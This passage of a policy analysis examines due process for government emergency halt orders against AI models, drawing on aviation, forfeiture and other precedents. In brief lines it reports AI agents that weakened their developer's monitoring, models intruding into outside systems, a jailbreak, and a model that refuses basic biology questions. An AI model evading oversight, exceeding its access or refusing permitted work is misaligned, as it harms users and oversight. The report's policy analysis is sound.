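If a repair adds a classifier that blocks 99% of the harm, the daily harm falls from $200 million to $2 million, which is less than the $10 million a day that the shutdown costs. The official should then lift the order, even if it is certain that the original system was dangerous.

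Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency orders*, the FAA official who issued an emergency compliance order "may" withdraw it once there is no longer an imminent hazard. An AI law could make withdrawal mandatory at that point, and let the company force a decision by submitting new test results. When the FAA uses a broader emergency power in the U.S. Code, it must immediately begin a formal proceeding. A similar duty for AI would make officials look for new evidence from the first day, when they might otherwise move on to the next crisis.

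### Expiry and renewal

An expiry clause helps only if officials can't keep renewing the order on the same facts. Congress once allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to suspend trading in a stock without a hearing for up to ten days. The commission issued one such order after another to suspend trading in the shares of Canadian Javelin for more than a year. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not use one set of facts to justify a series of suspensions. Congress had allowed longer suspensions elsewhere in the law, but only after notice and a hearing.

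The ruling is encouraging for companies, but it depended on the ten-day limit that Congress had set. The House bill has no such limit for a court to enforce.

The Atlantic Council proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence. Fable 5 was back after 19 days, so this clause would not have taken effect in June. It might still have strengthened Anthropic's position, because the company would have known from the first evening when the order would end if officials found no new evidence.

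The think tank would also require officials to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The word "ongoing" might prevent action against a genuine threat, although the think tank says its rules would not, because officials could not make that finding about a dangerous model that had not yet done any damage. Researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, for example, before anyone had publicly reported an attack with it.

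### National security and secret evidence

Judges often defer to the executive on national security. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a worker denied a security clearance, the Supreme Court said that courts are reluctant to interfere in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could therefore provide otherwise for AI, for example by requiring substantial evidence for every halt order and telling judges to review that evidence.

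Deference to officials makes more sense on some questions than on others. Officials probably know more than a judge about what foreign hackers are planning, but not about whether a company can reach a model running on someone else's servers. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was based on a factual mistake about that second question, which a judge can settle with an engineer's testimony.

Secret evidence makes review harder. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. The court also held that Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence, and it did not review the president's judgment about the danger. An AI company could rely on this ruling to demand more than the verbal description that Anthropic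 received, but perhaps not much more if officials classified the rest.

Secrecy is also less useful against an AI developer than against most companies. If the evidence concerns a flaw in the developer's model, the developer needs to see that evidence to repair the flaw. Officials may have good reason to hide how they learned of the flaw, but they seldom have good reason to hide the flaw itself.

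As a compromise, Britain uses security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, to examine secret evidence on behalf of a party that can't see it. The advocates generally can't discuss the evidence with that party afterwards. This would be a severe handicap in an AI case, because the people best able to explain a strange log are usually the company's engineers.

### Paying for a mistaken order

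When the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy the poultry, it assumed that the owner could recover the money later. It quoted a Massachusetts case about officials who had killed a horse because they thought it had a contagious disease. The Massachusetts court said the officials had acted "at their peril" and had to pay if the horse was healthy.

Federal officials no longer face that risk. Since 1988 the government has generally replaced them as the defendant when someone sues them for ordinary wrongs committed at work, and it is immune from claims over discretionary decisions. A company that defeated a halt order would get its model back but probably no damages. A later hearing therefore protects the company less than it would have in 1908, which weakens the old argument for acting without an earlier one.

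The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. *Hodel* explains that courts have no set formula for deciding whether a taking has occurred. They look at the economic impact, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A 19-day halt for safety reasons would probably not count as a taking. A company would have a much stronger claim if the government kept and used its model weights.

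Congress could pay companies for mistaken orders anyway, but this might make officials too cautious. At exactly the 5% threshold, 19 out of 20 orders would stop a harmless system. An agency that had to pay $10 million a day from its own budget for each of those 19 would soon stop issuing orders, including the one in 20 that would have prevented a disaster. Congress would do better to pay only for the days after officials had enough evidence to lift the order. Officials could then act quickly on weak evidence but would have a reason not to leave a mistaken order in place.

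### Whether a model is speech

Under *Ewing*, a later hearing is enough when "only property rights" are at stake. An AI company could argue that its model is also a form of speech, for which the Constitution requires much more. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go promptly to court and prove the case there. If the same rule applied to halt orders, the Secretary would have to sue the company within days instead of waiting for the company to sue.

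The free-speech argument is weaker for a model's weights than for its answers. Around 2000, a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech, partly because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reason is harder to apply to weights, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. Users do read a chatbot's answers, and they may have a right to receive them even if the chatbot has no rights of its own. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the companion service Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

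Even if courts treat a model's answers as speech, the reason for the order would still matter. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because customers used it for prostitution, not because of the books it sold. An order to stop an agent that breaks into hospital computers would resemble that case. An order based on what a model tells its users, such as how to exploit a software flaw, would be closer to censorship, although ready-to-run code does more than convey an idea.

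A speech claim would not necessarily defeat an order either. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, even while assuming that the law burdened speech. The government had filed classified evidence, but the justices relied only on the public record. Courts might do the same in a case about a popular chatbot, which would limit what officials could keep secret.

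### The European procedure

EU law assumes the opposite, that officials should normally hear the company before they act. But once an order is in force, a European company is in much the same position as an American one. If the Commission ordered a model off the market, the provider would have about two months to challenge the order in the EU's General Court, and the order would apply in the meantime.

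The court's president can suspend a decision, but the company has to show a plausible case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. Lost income rarely counts, because the court assumes money can make up for it later. An AI developer would probably have to show that the order threatened its survival or that it would permanently lose its place in the market. But compensation is uncertain, because the EU pays damages only for a sufficiently serious breach of the law.

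European judges have been less willing to accept security claims without evidence. The EU froze the assets of a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, because a United Nations committee had listed him as a supporter of terrorism. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled for Kadi because officials had not produced evidence for any of their allegations. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis, and that officials can't use secrecy to withhold the evidence from the judges themselves.

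## What civil forfeiture shows about abuse of seizure powers

A right to a hearing after officials have acted does little for owners who can't use it. Governments have halted too few AI systems to show how that right works in practice, but there are decades of evidence from civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the property instead of its owner. American police and federal agents use it to take cash, cars and houses that they connect with a crime. The Institute for Justice's *Policing for Profit*, whose fourth edition came out in March 2026, counts at least $82 billion in forfeitures of all kinds since 2000. The institute is a nonprofit law firm that represents owners and wants to abolish civil forfeiture, so it isn't neutral, though much of its data comes from government records.

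### From the stop to the sale

A forfeiture case often starts with a traffic stop or a search. Under federal law and in most states, officers can take property without charging anyone if they have probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the property is connected with a crime.

In October 2020, police in Rochester, New York, searched the apartment of Cristal Starling, who ran a food cart, because they believed her boyfriend was a drug dealer. According to the Institute for Justice, which represented her, the police found nothing illegal there but took $8,040 she had saved for a food truck. They gave it to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, which notified her that it intended to keep the money.

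If nobody files a claim within about five weeks of such a notice, a federal agency can keep cash and most other property without going to court, a process called administrative forfeiture. If someone does file, prosecutors generally have 90 days to sue or give the property back, and if they sue, the owner has to file a second claim with the court. Starling filed the first claim without a lawyer and didn't know about the second. The DEA asked for a default judgment and the court granted it, even though her boyfriend, by then her ex, had been acquitted. An appeals court reopened her case in 2023.

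At a hearing in federal court, the government must show that the property is more likely than not subject to forfeiture. An owner who says someone else misused the property must prove her own innocence. State rules vary, and a few states allow forfeiture only after a criminal conviction.

An agency that wins a forfeiture case can spend seized cash and can sell or use a seized car. Federal agencies have kept all their proceeds since 1984, and most states let police and prosecutors keep some or all of theirs. Local police can also pass a seizure to a federal agency and get back up to 80% of the proceeds through the equitable sharing program. Rochester's police could have received about $6,400 of Starling's savings this way. The Institute for Justice's *A Large and Lucrative Program* reports that over 5,000 state and local agencies are certified to take part, and that the program has paid them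 more than $10 billion since 2000.

Most owners lose their property without a judge hearing both sides. The Institute for Justice found that 71% of the Justice Department's forfeitures were administrative, and that in three states with data, 62% to 76% of seizures ended in default. Judges decided only 4% of cases in a large Indiana sample.

Police explain this by saying that a drug courier has every reason not to claim the cash. That must be true of some defaults, though the data can't show how many. But an innocent owner may also have a good reason to give up. Across 24 states, half of all cash forfeitures were worth less than $1,678, and the institute estimates that a lawyer would cost $3,300 for a simple case. An owner who was certain to get $1,678 back would still lose $1,622 by hiring a lawyer, unless the court ordered the government to pay the bill.

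### What Congress and the Supreme Court changed

Before 2000, the federal government needed only to show probable cause in a forfeiture case, and the owner then had to prove that the property was not subject to forfeiture. The Civil Asset Forfeiture Reform Act moved the burden of proof to the government. It also set deadlines for notices and lawsuits, created a uniform defense for innocent owners, and required the government to pay the legal fees of owners who substantially win. These changes help owners who get to court, but Congress did not change the agencies' share of forfeiture proceeds. *Civil asset forfeiture, equitable sharing, and policing for profit* (Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams, 2011) states that pressure from law enforcement groups had weakened important parts of the bill.

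In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court limited how much a state can take by holding that the Constitution's ban on excessive fines applies to the states. Tyson Timbs had pleaded guilty to dealing in drugs in Indiana after selling about $400 worth of heroin to undercover officers. Police had seized his Land Rover, which he had bought for about $42,000 with insurance money from his father's death. The maximum fine for his crime was $10,000. The Court sent the case back to Indiana's courts, and Timbs got the car back in 2020, seven years after police took it.

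Halima Culley lent her car to her son, and Alabama police seized it after finding marijuana, though she had committed no crime. She asked for an early hearing on whether the state could keep the car until the forfeiture hearing. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but no separate early one. By then Culley had won as an innocent owner, after 20 months without the car.

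Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority in *Culley* but doubted that modern forfeiture gives owners due process. According to JURIST's *US Supreme Court upholds civil forfeiture without immediate hearing* (2024), he criticized agencies for seizing property that is easy to turn into cash and worth too little to justify a lawsuit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a similar point in dissent.

### Whether the money changes what police do

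Gorsuch was describing a motive, which is hard to observe directly, so economists have compared places where police keep more of the money from forfeitures with places where they keep less.

Baicker and Jacobson (2004), in *Finders Keepers*, collected records of seizures under state law in five states with different sharing rules. When police could keep an extra 10 percentage points of the proceeds, they seized about 19 cents more per resident, an increase of about 17% over the average of $1.14. Where counties let police benefit fully from the money, the increase was about 28 cents, or 25%. Police in those places also made more drug arrests, and a larger share of those arrests were for possession rather than sale.

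Baicker and Jacobson found that counties often kept police from benefiting. When police received a dollar through the federal program, the county cut its own contribution to their budget by at least a dollar the following year, and by more when it was short of money. The federal share, though generous on paper, may therefore have left police no richer, and police responded to what they gained after these cuts. The study's main weakness is that none of the five states changed its sharing rule during the period, so Baicker and Jacobson were comparing a few states that differ in many other ways.

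Holcomb and colleagues studied 563 police agencies and found that those with strict state laws used the federal program slightly more. If a state let police keep another 25 percentage points of their forfeitures, federal payments fell by about 2 cents per resident, compared with an average of 40 cents. The Institute for Justice partly funded the study but had no role in the analysis.

Makowsky et al. (2019), in *To Serve and Collect*, found that where officials could easily keep forfeiture revenue, drug arrests of Black and Hispanic people rose with the local government's deficit, as did property seizures, but drug arrests of white people did not. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for this difference. McDonald, in *Does Civil Forfeiture Fight Crime?*, also cites a 2016 study by Brian Kelly and Maureen Kole as evidence that forfeiture revenue leads police to concentrate on drug crime.

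In a 2017 review, the Justice Department's inspector general examined 100 cases in which the DEA had taken cash without a warrant and without finding drugs. The agency could show for only 44 of them that the seizure had helped an investigation or led to an arrest or prosecution. The inspector general's staff chose these cases because they looked risky, so the figure doesn't describe DEA seizures in general. In 2024 the inspector general reported that a DEA group had been paying an airline employee a share of the cash it seized from passengers whose names the employee supplied. The department suspended most such searches of passengers at airports and stations that November.

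Agencies adapted when legislators tried to limit equitable sharing. The Institute for Justice's *Evaluating Efforts to Reform Equitable Sharing* covers six states that barred police from sharing property below a certain value, such as $50,000 in Colorado. The laws had exceptions, such as for seizures in which a federal agency took part. After the reforms, agencies in those states still shared 4,415 items worth less than the minimum. The proportion of seizures with a warrant rose from 28% to 56%, which the institute takes as a sign that police changed their methods to fit the exceptions. Some of this change may be an improvement, since a warrant at least involves a judge.

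New Mexico and the District of Columbia almost completely ended federal sharing of forfeiture proceeds with their police by sending the proceeds to their general funds. Federal rules require the shared money to benefit the police agency, so their agencies could no longer take part. This worked better than the minimum values, probably because police had nothing to gain by looking for a way around it.

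### Whether forfeiture reduces crime

Law enforcement officials say forfeiture takes the profit out of crime and deprives gangs of working capital. They also point out that the government can use a civil case to take the money of a suspect who has died or fled abroad, and that it has used forfeited money to compensate fraud victims. If the power prevents a lot of crime, some mistakes may be worth accepting.

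The most favorable evidence comes from *Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2017), which studied the 1984 law that created equitable sharing. Crime fell by about 17% in places where the new federal program let police keep more of the proceeds from seizures than state law had allowed. Drug arrests rose by about 37%. Road deaths also increased, apparently because police spent less time enforcing traffic laws.

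In 2015, New Mexico abolished civil forfeiture and stopped police from keeping the proceeds of criminal forfeiture. The chair of the state's sheriffs' association had warned that drug cartels would increase their money laundering there tenfold, according to the Institute for Justice (2024). In *Does Civil Forfeiture Fight Crime?*, McDonald, Weeks and Carpenter (2024) compared nine years of New Mexico's monthly crime figures with those of neighboring states and found that crime didn't get worse. In an earlier version, McDonald ran 20 analyses against Colorado and Texas, and only one showed a significant effect, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% level.

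McDonald and her colleagues work for the Institute for Justice. A small effect could easily be lost in county crime figures, but a disaster of the kind the sheriffs predicted would probably have shown up. The institute's *Research Finds Forfeiture Does Not Reduce Crime* also lists three studies by Brian Kelly, who found no meaningful link between forfeiture revenue and how well police solve crimes. Two of the studies also found no link between forfeiture revenue and drug use.

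One way to reconcile these results is that the 1984 law gave police more resources when crime was high, and that resources reduce crime wherever they come from. Baicker and Jacobson's finding that counties cut police budgets in response to seizures makes this explanation less certain. If the explanation is right, a legislature could get the same benefit by giving police a larger budget and not letting them keep what they seize.

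### The $10,000 rule

A precise law may not prevent much of this abuse. American banks must report any cash transaction over $10,000. Customers who split up their deposits or withdrawals to avoid the report commit a crime called structuring, even if they earned the money honestly and paid tax on it.

The $10,000 threshold fixes exactly when a bank must report, but whether a customer has broken the law depends on intent. A shop owner who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $8,000 on Tuesday may be hiding something, or she may have an insurance policy that covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises. To win a forfeiture, the government must show that the owner knew about the reporting requirement and meant to evade it.

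The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) mostly seized first and asked about intent afterwards. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, or TIGTA, took a random sample of their civil structuring cases from fiscal years 2012 to 2014. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) reports on 301 of them:

| Result | Cases |
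|---|---|
| Auditors couldn't trace the money | 23 |
| Illegal source or other illegal activity | 26 |
| Legal source, but investigators found tax violations | 21 |
| Legal source and no other crime | 231 |

The program's stated purpose was to disrupt criminal enterprises, but 252 of the 278 traceable cases (91%) involved legal money. Most of that money belonged to businesses such as shops, restaurants and gas stations. In the 231 cases with no other crime, owners forfeited $17.1 million.

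Judges had approved 94% of the seizures in advance, based on a list of deposits and the agency's account of it. In the 235 cases with usable paperwork, auditors found only six in which anyone had interviewed the owner beforehand. Agents usually interviewed owners after the seizure, often without saying that they had already taken the money. They advised the owner of the right to remain silent in only five of 229 interviews. In 54 interviews, the owner gave a reasonable business explanation for the deposits, such as the insurance limit. In 43 of these, the auditors found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation.

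Only one owner whose money came from legal sources took her case to judgment. She won because the government had missed its 90-day deadline. The 231 owners lost about $74,000 each on average, which would have paid for a lawyer, so legal fees can't fully explain why so few went to judgment. Some owners probably feared prosecution. In at least 37 settlements, the government appeared to have agreed not to bring criminal charges if the owner gave up some or all of the money. TIGTA couldn't establish whether officials had raised the threat of prosecution solely to win the civil case.

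The IRS answered, correctly, that the law had never required the money to come from crime. Many of the owners had probably broken the law as written. In 141 of the 229 interviews, the owner knew about the reporting requirement and admitted staying under $10,000 on purpose. The agency also said it often seized money before the interview so that nobody could move it.

But the law didn't require the IRS to pursue these people either. Agents and prosecutors chose them from everyone whose deposits looked suspicious, and their choices varied widely by location, with five of the agency's 25 field offices conducting 45% of the investigations. Some prosecutors' offices encouraged "quick hit" cases that ended in a seizure and a settlement. The government kept $57.5 million from structuring seizures between 2012 and 2015, of which $25.3 million went to other agencies. These practices are consistent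 with a revenue motive, though quick cases also improve an office's statistics.

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing money from legal sources for structuring alone except in "exceptional circumstances". Investigations with such civil seizures fell from 171 that year to 22 the next. In 2016 the IRS began writing to about 1,860 past owners to tell them how to ask for their money back. But the limit on seizures was only a policy, which a later official could have changed. Money Laundering News (2017) reported that members of both parties had reintroduced a bill to restrict the seizures, and Congress put its main provisions into the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS can now seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. Owners can also demand a court hearing within 30 days.

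Congress stopped the abuse by specifying which violations officials could use the seizure power against, and it left the $10,000 threshold unchanged. A trigger for AI orders could fail in the same way if it counted incidents exactly but let officials choose which of the dozens of companies with an incident to act against.

### Where AI cases differ

The typical owner in a forfeiture case has little in common with Anthropic. Six differences affect how much of this evidence applies to halt orders.

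| | Typical civil forfeiture | Halt order against a large AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for officials | Often a large share of the proceeds | None directly |
| Value at stake | $1,678 for the median cash forfeiture | Possibly millions of dollars a day |
| Ability to litigate | Few owners have a lawyer | The company has many |
| Number of cases | Many thousands a year | Very few |
| Urgency | Low once police hold the property | High for as long as a dangerous system could run |
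| Political motive | Officers seldom know the owner | Officials know the company and may be quarreling with it |

Researchers have studied revenue more than any other motive, but it hardly applies to an order that only switches a model off. The agency gets nothing to sell, and federal fines normally go to the Treasury unless Congress decides otherwise. Officials can still gain in other ways. Anthropic's promise of compute for government testing was worth money to agencies that need it, whoever suggested it. If a law let officials seize chips and then use them, the incentive would be much the same as in forfeiture. New Mexico's rule that agencies can't keep what they seize would weaken the incentive here too.

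Political motives are a serious worry with AI, as Judge Lin's finding of retaliation by the Pentagon showed, but the forfeiture studies offer almost no evidence about them. Removing the financial reward wouldn't stop an official who wants to punish a critic. Annenberg Classroom's *Court Rules Ban On Excessive Fines Applies To States* (2019) notes that in *Timbs*, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned that governments could use excessive fines to retaliate against political enemies. An AI company could cite *Timbs* against a ruinous fine, but a halt order that protects the public is probably not a fine.

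Halting an AI system may also be urgent in a way that forfeiture is not. Once police have a suspect's cash in a safe, waiting a month to decide who owns it endangers nobody. By the break-even test, a halt order that might prevent an enormous loss can be justified despite doubts that would make it outrageous to take someone's savings. The evidence that forfeiture prevents crime is mixed at best, but given these differences, it doesn't show that halting a dangerous model would achieve little.

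The small number of AI cases makes abuse harder to prove. TIGTA could find a pattern only because it had 431 similar cases to sample from, and no auditor will have that many halt orders to compare. Reviewers would have to examine each order on its own evidence.

The structuring audit allows a rough estimate of how much bad selection would matter. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, an honest official stopped four dangerous systems and five harmless ones. Only 47 of the 278 traceable structuring cases, or 17%, involved any other crime. If an AI official had the same success rate, the four correct stops would come with about 20 harmless ones, 15 more than the honest official made. If each stop cost $20 million, discretion would still do better than the fixed rule, because it would take 49 abusive stops to cancel its advantage. At $200 million per stop, four would be enough, so discretion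 would do far worse. The IRS program was under heavy criticism when TIGTA audited it, so it may well be worse than most. But it shows that officials can choose this badly for years while judges approve nearly every case.

### What carries over to AI

Large companies can pay for lawyers, but they would still lose money while waiting for a court to rule. If a shutdown costs $10 million a day, the figure used earlier, and a court would need 60 days to overturn the order while a settlement would take 19, as in June, even a company certain to win in court would save money by settling, as long as its concessions were worth less than $410 million. Cristal Starling faced a complicated procedure, and owners of small sums face legal bills. Like delay, these obstacles give people with good cases a reason to give up.

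Officials who know this can ask for more than they could win. More than 86% of the contested cases in the Indiana sample ended in a settlement, and the owners usually got back at least half of the property's value and gave up the rest. An agency with a weak case can thus keep part of the property without having to prove anything. A company in a similar position might accept permanent restrictions on a model that was never dangerous. It would have even more reason to settle if the same officials could also fine it, investigate it or delay its next release, much as the owners in the structuring cases faced the threat of prosecution.

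One-sided review would also be a problem under an AI law. The judges in the structuring cases were independent, but they still approved seizures of lawfully earned money because nobody had told them about the insurance policies. Requiring officials to get a judge's approval before halting an AI system would stop some baseless orders. It wouldn't catch a mistake that only the company could point out, unless the judge also saw a short reply from the company.

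An AI company's customers may be the people most like ordinary forfeiture victims. Culley lost her car for 20 months because of what her son did. A small firm can likewise lose the model it depends on because of what the developer or another customer did. The firm may not be able to afford a lawsuit, and the House bill's petition procedure is for the company that received the order. Legion's suit over its lost access to Anthropic's models resembled an innocent owner's claim in a forfeiture case. Officials can't always restore one customer's access to a dangerous model, but if they had to consider customers' evidence, they might learn sooner that a narrower order would be enough.

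Forfeiture's oldest use fits some AI emergencies well. In the early United States, officials used it mainly in piracy, customs and tax cases, partly because they could seize a ship in port when its owner was abroad and out of a court's reach. An AI agent running on rented servers under a false name presents the same difficulty, since officials can find the machines but not the person responsible. A legal action against the property makes sense when nobody is available to sue, but much less sense when the owner is a company with a known address.

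## What shutdown powers deter and what a shutdown costs

A power to halt AI systems can change what companies do even if officials never use it. A developer that fears a shutdown may delay a model's release, limit its capabilities or invest less, and may tell officials less about what goes wrong. If officials do order a shutdown, everyone who relies on the model loses it, including people using it for ordinary work.

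### Useful caution and lost work

Lawmakers want some of this caution. If a developer holds back a model that could help someone build a weapon, the power has served its purpose without officials having to issue an order. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful, useful work because they fear how officials might use the power.

Companies became more cautious after June. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the classifier it added to bring the model back blocks more of them. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that the returned model refused basic biology questions. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only in July.

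If officials found a serious flaw during a delay like that, customers got a safer product, but if they found nothing, customers just waited longer for the same one.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Another source called this "a de-facto licensing regime". The official gave no way to measure that level, so a developer with a slightly weaker model has to guess whether the requirement applies, and may wait for an approval it doesn't need. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to ship its next model. OpenAI shipped GPT-5.6 within weeks, though more cautiously than it might have otherwise.

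Researchers have to measure safety as well as output to tell whether rules deter dangerous work or useful work. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, measured both for medical devices. US regulators had relaxed the rules for some established types of device but not others, and Rogers compared the two groups before and after the change. Companies developed more and better devices of the deregulated types, and the increase was largest among small companies with little experience of regulation. Deaths and serious injuries from faulty devices did not measurably increase. This suggests that the stricter rules had mostly held back useful work.

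A similar study of AI could use a fixed set of requests that outside experts had labeled harmful or harmless. Before and after a new law took effect, testers would give these requests to models the law covered and to models too small for it to cover. Suppose the covered models' harmful answers fell from 10% to 2%, their refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 4%, and the small models didn't change. The law's effect would then be mostly useful deterrence. If the covered models' harmful answers instead stayed at 10% and their refusals of harmless requests rose to 15%, the law would have discouraged lawful work without reducing harmful answers.

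This test would miss models that companies never released, and those may be the largest loss. Researchers could compare how many models companies release just above and just below the law's compute threshold. But so few companies train models that large that one company's bad year could decide the result.

### Investment when the rules are unclear

Companies have a reason to delay spending that they can't undo. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and would earn $1.3 billion, but there is a 20% chance that officials will block it and it will earn nothing. Training it now earns an average profit of $40 million. If the developer waits until the rules are clear and trains the model only if officials would allow it, the average profit is $240 million, since it makes $300 million in 80% of cases and spends nothing on training in the rest.

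Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, found this kind of caution across many industries. Companies invested less when uncertainty about future policy and regulation, measured by an index based on news coverage, was high. Purdue University (2017) reports their estimate that a doubling of uncertainty was associated with a drop of about 8.7% in quarterly investment rates. The link was stronger for companies whose investments were hard to reverse and for those that depended on government spending.

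AI developers fit the first description fairly well. A developer can't recover what it spent training a model that officials then block, although it can reuse the chips. But waiting is expensive in AI, because a rival may release a better model first. In the example above, waiting would lose its advantage if the delay cut the model's earnings from $1.3 billion to $1.05 billion. The index also covers uncertainty about everything from taxes to wars, and it tends to rise in bad times, when companies would invest less anyway. The 8.7% is therefore a poor estimate of what a shutdown power would do to AI investment.

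FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) provides a little direct evidence from June, comparing one forecaster's estimates for Anthropic before and after the order. The middle estimate of the company's value 90 days after its stock market debut rose only slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion. The low estimate, set so that the value had a 10% chance of being below it, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the forecaster had expected after the order.

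These are one forecaster's judgments, but they suggest the order looked like a rare and expensive risk rather than a lasting obstacle. Investors in a small developer with a single product might have been less calm.

Ariel Stern's 2017 study of medical devices examines a narrower uncertainty, about what a regulator will ask for. She found that the first company to seek US approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited about seven months longer than the companies that followed it. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Smith School of Business reports that the regulator published guidance on nine devices, setting out what an application should contain and how officials would evaluate it. Approval times for later applicants then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to the school.

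Stern's finding is the better guide to rules for testing models before release, because a developer waiting for permission is in much the same position as a device maker. It applies less well to emergency orders, which most models will never receive. Guidance may also go out of date sooner for AI than for a type of heart valve. Still, the study gives officials a good reason to publish what satisfied them in the first case, which Commerce did not do with Fable 5.

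### Reports that can lead to a shutdown

A company that could lose its product because of an incident report has a reason to write a vague report or none at all. Suppose that reporting an incident brings a 20% chance of a 19-day halt that costs the company $10 million a day. Reporting then costs $38 million on average. If the company stays silent, suppose there is a 10% chance that officials find out, halt the model for the same 19 days and fine the company $2 million for each of the 60 days the report is late. Silence then costs $31 million on average. A company that cared only about money would report the incident only if the chance of discovery were above about 12%.

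The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if it can be used against them, and proposes a threshold for review that does not depend on what companies volunteer. Outside testers may also hesitate to share what they find. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and within days Amazon's cloud customers had lost access to the model.

Aviation regulators deal with this problem by protecting people who report. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA has received roughly two million reports, but nobody knows how many it would have received without this protection.

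In 2001 Denmark introduced a confidential system that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for incidents they reported promptly. Reports rose from about 15 in a year to more than 900. Reporting was mandatory, so the protection may not explain the whole increase, and many of the additional reports concerned minor events. Even so, controllers had evidently left many incidents unreported before the change.

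Copying these systems for AI would be hard. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but a report about thousands of agents sharing a data center would identify the developer even without a name. Aviation also gives more protection to the person who reports than to the aircraft, which the FAA can still ground if pilots' reports reveal a dangerous fault.

AI companies have disclosed a good deal since June, which counts against the simplest version of this worry. Anthropic disclosed four intrusions by its models into outside systems, and OpenAI described agents that had weakened the company's monitoring. Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and opened a program for outside researchers to submit them. The order therefore probably increased how much Anthropic tells officials.

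OpenAI's record is more mixed. It acknowledged its agents' posts on a German wiki only after outsiders had found them, and it told Australia about the Medicare breach months after it happened. Fear of a shutdown might explain these delays, but so might embarrassment or slow detection. None of these disclosures shows how the House bill would affect disclosure, because no law yet makes such incidents grounds for an order.

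Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, is a clearer example of a company withholding information. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging at first. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. The threat of suspension may have encouraged the concealment, but the concealment also made the punishment worse. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

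### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy became the first Western country to block a popular chatbot around April 1, 2023, when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. In mid-April it published conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI made changes, and ChatGPT was available in Italy again by the end of the month.

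*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used Italy's sudden block on ChatGPT to measure what programmers lost. It used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare programmers in Italy with others in Austria and France who still had ChatGPT. The headline result was that Italian output, measured only by finished software releases, fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. But the typical user published releases on only about 2% of days, and broader measures of activity showed no clear change.

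Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced this result. They followed more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. Experienced programmers' overall output showed no consistent change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work improved. The likely reason is that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023, and less experienced programmers were worse at noticing the errors.

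*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same block and found an immediate 8.7% drop in productivity. The drop may have been larger for people who couldn't reach ChatGPT, because some Italians got around the block and researchers couldn't separate them from the rest. If a fifth of users got around it and lost no productivity, the others would have lost about 10.9%.

The 2023 version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study found more Google searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, and more use of Tor, an anonymous browsing tool. These workarounds limited the harm to users, but they would also make blocking a dangerous model less effective. They would not have worked during the June shutdown, because Anthropic switched the model off in every country.

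Italy's experience is a weak guide to the cost of a shutdown now. Programmers have AI do far more of their work than in 2023, and its answers are much better. Italians could also still use other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, so the studies measure the effect of losing one product rather than all AI.

### What happened while Fable 5 was offline

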